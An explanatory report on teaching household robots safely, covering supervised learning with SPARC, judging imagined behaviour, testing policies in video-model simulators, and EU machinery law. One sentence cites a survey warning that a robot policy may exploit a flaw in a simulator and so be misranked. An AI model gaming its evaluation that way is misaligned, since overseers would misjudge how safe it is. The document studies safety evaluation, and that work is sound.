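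The program, rather than the player, set the rewards. It recorded 0.5 for an action the player had chosen and 0.25 for one the player had allowed. Sophie could therefore learn that an action was wrong without carrying it out.

Forty people, most of whom knew little about machine learning, taught Sophie in three sessions with SPARC and three with rewards and hints. Half used SPARC first. Each session ended when the teacher clicked "Sophie is ready" or after 25 minutes, and Sophie then tried to bake the cake alone.

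| | Rewards and hints | SPARC |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher: failures per session | 3.2 | 0 |
| Researcher: teaching time | 4.5 min | 0.6 min |
| Participants: workload, if they used this method first | 12.9 | 9.0 |
| Participants: workload, if they used it second | 13.9 | 7.4 |

With SPARC, participants' robots failed less often during training in every session and performed better afterwards. By the last SPARC session, more than half of the participants taught the whole task without any failures. Almost all participants (38 of 40) preferred SPARC, and half of the 40 gave reasons related to control.

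The comparison probably overstates SPARC's advantage. Only 12.5% of participants succeeded in teaching the task with rewards and hints, whereas only one person in 13 had failed in Thomaz and Breazeal's original study. Senft and colleagues suggest that the earlier participants knew more about machine learning. SPARC players could also choose any action, while hints covered only some of them. These differences affect how well Sophie learned, but not the safety result, which follows from the player's ability to prevent an action.

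That power depends on the player noticing in time. If they look away for two seconds, a wrong action goes ahead and the program records it as approved. The signal must also show what could go wrong. In the game, a look at an object was enough to identify the next action, but a robot arm that looked at a cup would not show its teacher whether it would carry the cup over the laptop.

The school study tested SPARC on a real robot instead of in a simulator. NAO, a small humanoid robot, sat across a large touchscreen from children aged eight to ten who were playing a game about food chains. The children had to keep ten animals alive by feeding them plants or other animals. NAO could encourage the children, remind them of the rules, draw attention to an animal or move one closer to its food. It chose among 655 possible actions using 210 measurements, such as each animal's energy and the time since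 the child last touched something.

A psychology PhD student who did not know how the algorithm worked supervised NAO from a tablet. At first she chose all its actions. NAO learned from these and began to propose its own, which went ahead after a short delay unless she cancelled them. The researchers compared three groups of 25 children:

| NAO's behaviour | Who chose its actions | Children's learning gain |
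|---|---|---|
| Gave only the initial instructions | Nobody | 0.12 |
| Learned under supervision | The teacher, with suggestions from NAO | 0.11 |
| Acted on its own | The policy it had learned | 0.14 |

The gain is the proportion of the material unknown to a child beforehand that the child had learned by the end, and the differences in gain are too small to matter. But during the game, children with either active robot discovered more correct food links than children with the passive one. NAO learned the timing of the teacher's actions well. When acting on its own, it used only the types of action she had demonstrated, but in different proportions.

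Senft and colleagues expected the teacher's workload to fall as NAO improved, but she accepted suggestions, rejected suggestions and started actions herself about as often as before. This was mainly because NAO made too many suggestions. In one minute with the 23rd child, it made eight. The teacher accepted two, replaced two with her own actions and told NAO to wait after the other four. In an early session, she wrote that she was cancelling everything to avoid inappropriate suggestions. Much later, she found NAO easy to control but wrote that she still usually stopped it from acting on its own suggestions, including valid ones.

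The teacher's habit of cancelling suggestions protected the children from bad ones, but it made her decisions a poor measure of training progress. Anyone who waited for her to stop cancelling would have concluded that NAO was never ready, although it did well when it acted alone. With only one teacher, the study can't show whether others would be as cautious. The possible harm was also mild, mainly annoyance or distress, and NAO's actions were short. A ten-second arm movement is harder to approve in advance because it can go wrong halfway through.

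### Judging imagined behaviour

With SPARC, the teacher sees only actions that the robot is about to take, in situations that arise. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents a method in which a program generates hypothetical situations and actions, including unsafe ones, and the teacher judges them before the robot acts.

The program first needs a model of the world that predicts what happens after each action. It uses this model to generate short sequences of behaviour, and the teacher labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Several neural networks learn to predict these labels, and together they form the robot's estimate of the objective. In each round, the program searches for four kinds of behaviour. For the coffee robot, they might look like this:

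| What the program looks for | Possible example | What the answer can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour the networks disagree about | The cup passes just beside the laptop | Where the unsafe area begins |
| Behaviour they rate highest | The cup crosses the laptop on the shortest path | A dangerous action that the robot thinks is good |
| Behaviour they rate lowest | The arm pours coffee onto the keyboard | Whether the robot recognises an accident |
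| Behaviour unlike anything labelled so far | The arm carries the cup behind the screen | Situations the teacher had not thought of |

The approach in the second row addresses the dilemma by letting the teacher see the shortest path across the laptop, label it unsafe and correct the objective without a spill.

The program must also keep its inventions believable, so it chooses the behaviour τ with the highest value of

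J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J measures how well τ fits one of the four aims, and p is the probability of τ under the model. A high λ keeps the behaviour realistic, while a low λ allows stranger and sometimes more informative examples.

Reddy and colleagues tested the method in a simple map with a goal and a trap. The agent started in the corner far from the trap during training, but in the final test it started in the opposite corner and had to go around the trap. Agents trained with methods that used feedback only on behaviour in the training environment recognised none of the unsafe positions and failed 75% of the time. The agent that learned from imagined behaviour recognised all the unsafe positions and never entered the trap.

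The early demonstrations led up and to the right towards the goal, so the networks at first rated positions further in that direction even higher. The program showed these positions to the simulated teacher as its highest-rated behaviour. The teacher labelled them neutral, which corrected the networks before the agent acted on the error.

This is good evidence that the idea can work, but the task was very easy for the program. The researchers wrote the rules of movement into the model by hand, and each question showed only a single jump to another point on the map. All the teachers were simulated and labelled everything correctly. When the agent started from the same corner in training and in the test, the method did no better than the alternatives, and sometimes worse, because real examples from the right place were more useful than imagined ones.

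They also tested a car-racing game with images, where the program had to learn its model from recordings of random driving. Imagined behaviour again led to better results than the alternatives. Results worsened most when they left out the lowest-rated behaviour, because the other questions seldom showed the car leaving the road. The program had to stay close to realistic driving because the images it invented freely were hard to understand, although that freedom was essential in the map task.

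Learning the model can itself be dangerous, because random driving includes driving off the road. Reddy and colleagues propose either reusing one model for many tasks, so the robot takes this risk only once, or building the model from safe demonstrations and records of past failures. But a model built only from safe demonstrations may predict accidents badly. If no demonstration includes a cup tipping over, the model might show the coffee staying in a tilted cup, and the teacher would label the movement safe.

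Teachers can also use the method to decide when to stop, which is once the highest-rated behaviour is what they want, the lowest-rated behaviour is truly bad, and the behaviour the networks disagree about would be hard for a person to judge too. Reddy and colleagues describe the method as a safer way to find errors than letting the robot act. They did not test whether real teachers would stop at the right time.

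### Trials in a video model

Imagined behaviour tests the robot's objective, but the robot's policy can still act differently from what would best meet that objective. Since 2025, researchers have tested policies by running complete trials inside video models. A video model takes a camera image and the robot's commands, and generates the images that should follow. The policy uses these images to choose new commands, and the cycle repeats until the trial ends.

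The most detailed safety tests come from Google DeepMind. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) further trained the video generator Veo 2 on recordings of robots so that it could predict the views from four cameras at once. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. Across 80 combinations of scene and instruction, the simulator ranked eight policies accurately but predicted lower success rates than they achieved in the real trials.

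The study measured ranking errors with the mean maximum rank violation, which is based on pairs of policies that the simulator put in the wrong order. Suppose three policies really succeed 50%, 60% and 90% of the time, but the simulator predicts 40%, 35% and 70%. It has swapped the first two, whose real success rates differ by 10 percentage points. Each policy's score is the largest real difference between it and any policy it was swapped with (0.10, 0.10 and 0), and the average of these scores is about 0.07. An average of 0 means that the simulator's order is right.

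The researchers then edited the opening image to create scenes the policies had not been trained for, and built the same scenes in the real world to check the simulator's predictions. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that an unfamiliar soft toy on the table would affect success least, a new background more, and a new object to pick up most. The rank violation was 0.06, and the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86. The videos also revealed a cause of failure. When told to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for the familiar banana instead.

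For the safety tests, a language model helped to create scenes with a hazard that the robot could avoid only by considering both the picture and the instruction. Two of the results show the dilemma of the dangerous trial clearly:

- The instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and a person's hand was close by. The gripper touched the hand.
- The instruction was "close the laptop", and a pair of scissors lay on it. The robot closed the lid on the scissors, which could have broken the screen.

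The researchers repeated these scenes on the real robot with props and saw the same unsafe behaviour. The simulator had revealed the errors without putting a hand or a laptop at risk. But these are selected examples, so they do not show how many dangerous actions the simulator would miss. The simulator also had trouble with contact between objects, especially small ones, and once made an object appear from nowhere. Most accidents involve contact, so this weakness matters more for safety tests than for ordinary ones. Each trial lasted only eight seconds, which is too short for many household tasks.

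Newer simulators closely match real-world results when comparing policies. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with real-world evaluations. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983, with a rank violation of 0.002, for six policies in 90 sessions each. However, the model in the second paper received the first image and the full sequence of commands for each session, so the test measured how well it predicts the results of given commands, but not how a policy would react to images the model generates.

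A high correlation between simulated and real success rates is enough for an engineer choosing between policies, but a teacher with a single robot needs to know how often it will fail. For the teacher, the size and direction of the simulator's error matter more than the correlation. A simulator that always predicted a success rate 20 points too low would still have a perfect correlation with the real rates.

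*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher success rates in its simulator than in reality across four tasks, whereas the Veo tests underestimated real success rates. Two other papers checked their video models against conventional physics simulators. *PrimeSim* (2026) ran eight policies from 300 starting positions each, and *DreamTrue* (2026) tested four policies on three tasks that use two robot arms, each at two levels of difficulty.

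| Video model | Compared with | Error in predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Veo simulator | Real robot | Too low |
| *Interactive World Simulator* | Real robot | Slightly too high |
| *PrimeSim* | Physics simulator | 2.8 points on average, 7.0 at most |
| The model that *PrimeSim* was compared with | Physics simulator | 8.3 points on average, and 12 to 18 too low for the three best policies |
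| *DreamTrue* | Physics simulator | 7.1 points on average |
| The models that *DreamTrue* was compared with | Physics simulator | 12.9 points on average, usually too high |

A test that overestimates a robot's ability can put people at risk, while one that underestimates it leads to extra teaching. The models in the last row often showed a robot completing the task after its grasp had failed, and this happened most with weak policies. According to the line that *DreamTrue* fits to their results, a policy that actually succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time. The line for *DreamTrue*'s own results gives about 9%. Partly trained robots often have weak policies, so their teachers are the most likely to be misled by invented successes.

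Even the smallest average error in the table is too large for some decisions. A simulator that is off by about three points can't distinguish a robot that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 4% of the time. Running hundreds of simulated trials is easy, but it only makes the estimate of the simulated failure rate more precise. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, adds that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulator. A robot that has just learned something unusual from its teacher could easily reach new situations.

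Choromanski and colleagues recommend large-scale testing in simulation and careful small-scale tests on real robots. For the coffee robot, a program could edit a laptop into a photo of the desk and first run the policy in that edited scene. If the video showed the cup crossing the laptop, the teacher could correct the robot straight away. If it didn't, a real trial with an empty cup would still be worthwhile.

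### Supervision, standards and the law

Some companies plan to have a person supervise the robot remotely during unfamiliar tasks. When 1X opened orders for its home humanoid NEO in October 2025, it offered to have an employee guide the robot through chores it did not know. This puts a trained person in charge of the riskiest attempts, but that person sees the home only through the robot's cameras. The owner, who knows which cup is fragile, may also find out little about what the robot has learned.

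Other makers focus on making the robot's body safer. In September 2026, Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid designed to work safely close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Such a design can protect people near the robot from injury, but the robot can still damage objects, for example by closing a laptop on a pair of scissors.

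*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology. ISO 10218, last revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. The reduced-speed mode in ISO 10218 lets a trained person check a new or changed program before the robot runs it at full speed. This check is hard to apply to a home robot whose policy changes after every correction and whose owner has no such training.

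In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) deals more directly with machines that change after sale. It applies from 20 January 2027, replacing the 2006 Machinery Directive, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) and a Northern Ireland Assembly document. When assessing risk, manufacturers must include changes in behaviour that they can foresee at the time of sale. A machine with "self-evolving" behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time.

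An outside body has to certify some of these machines. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* identifies them by their self-evolving behaviour and their use of machine learning for safety functions. A safety function might be a vision system that stops the arm when it detects a person. A robot that learns to fold towels but relies on a conventional emergency stop may therefore not need this certification. It is also unclear what counts as self-evolving. The testing company Intertek, in *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, thinks the term may include models that a manufacturer trained before the sale, if they adapt while in use.

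The regulation also covers changes that the manufacturer did not plan. According to the certification company Nemko, anyone who makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk so that the machine may no longer meet the safety requirements. They must have the machine's conformity assessed again and give it a new CE mark. A plant nursery that teaches its own robot might take on these duties if the manufacturer had not allowed for that kind of teaching. Showing the robot a new tray of plants is probably part of its intended use, but teaching it to handle a knife may not be.

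The EU's rules on AI in machines are still incomplete. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, so that manufacturers don't have to assess the same machine twice (text reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them. EUROGIP notes that until it does, the general health and safety requirements apply in full, and manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet those requirements.
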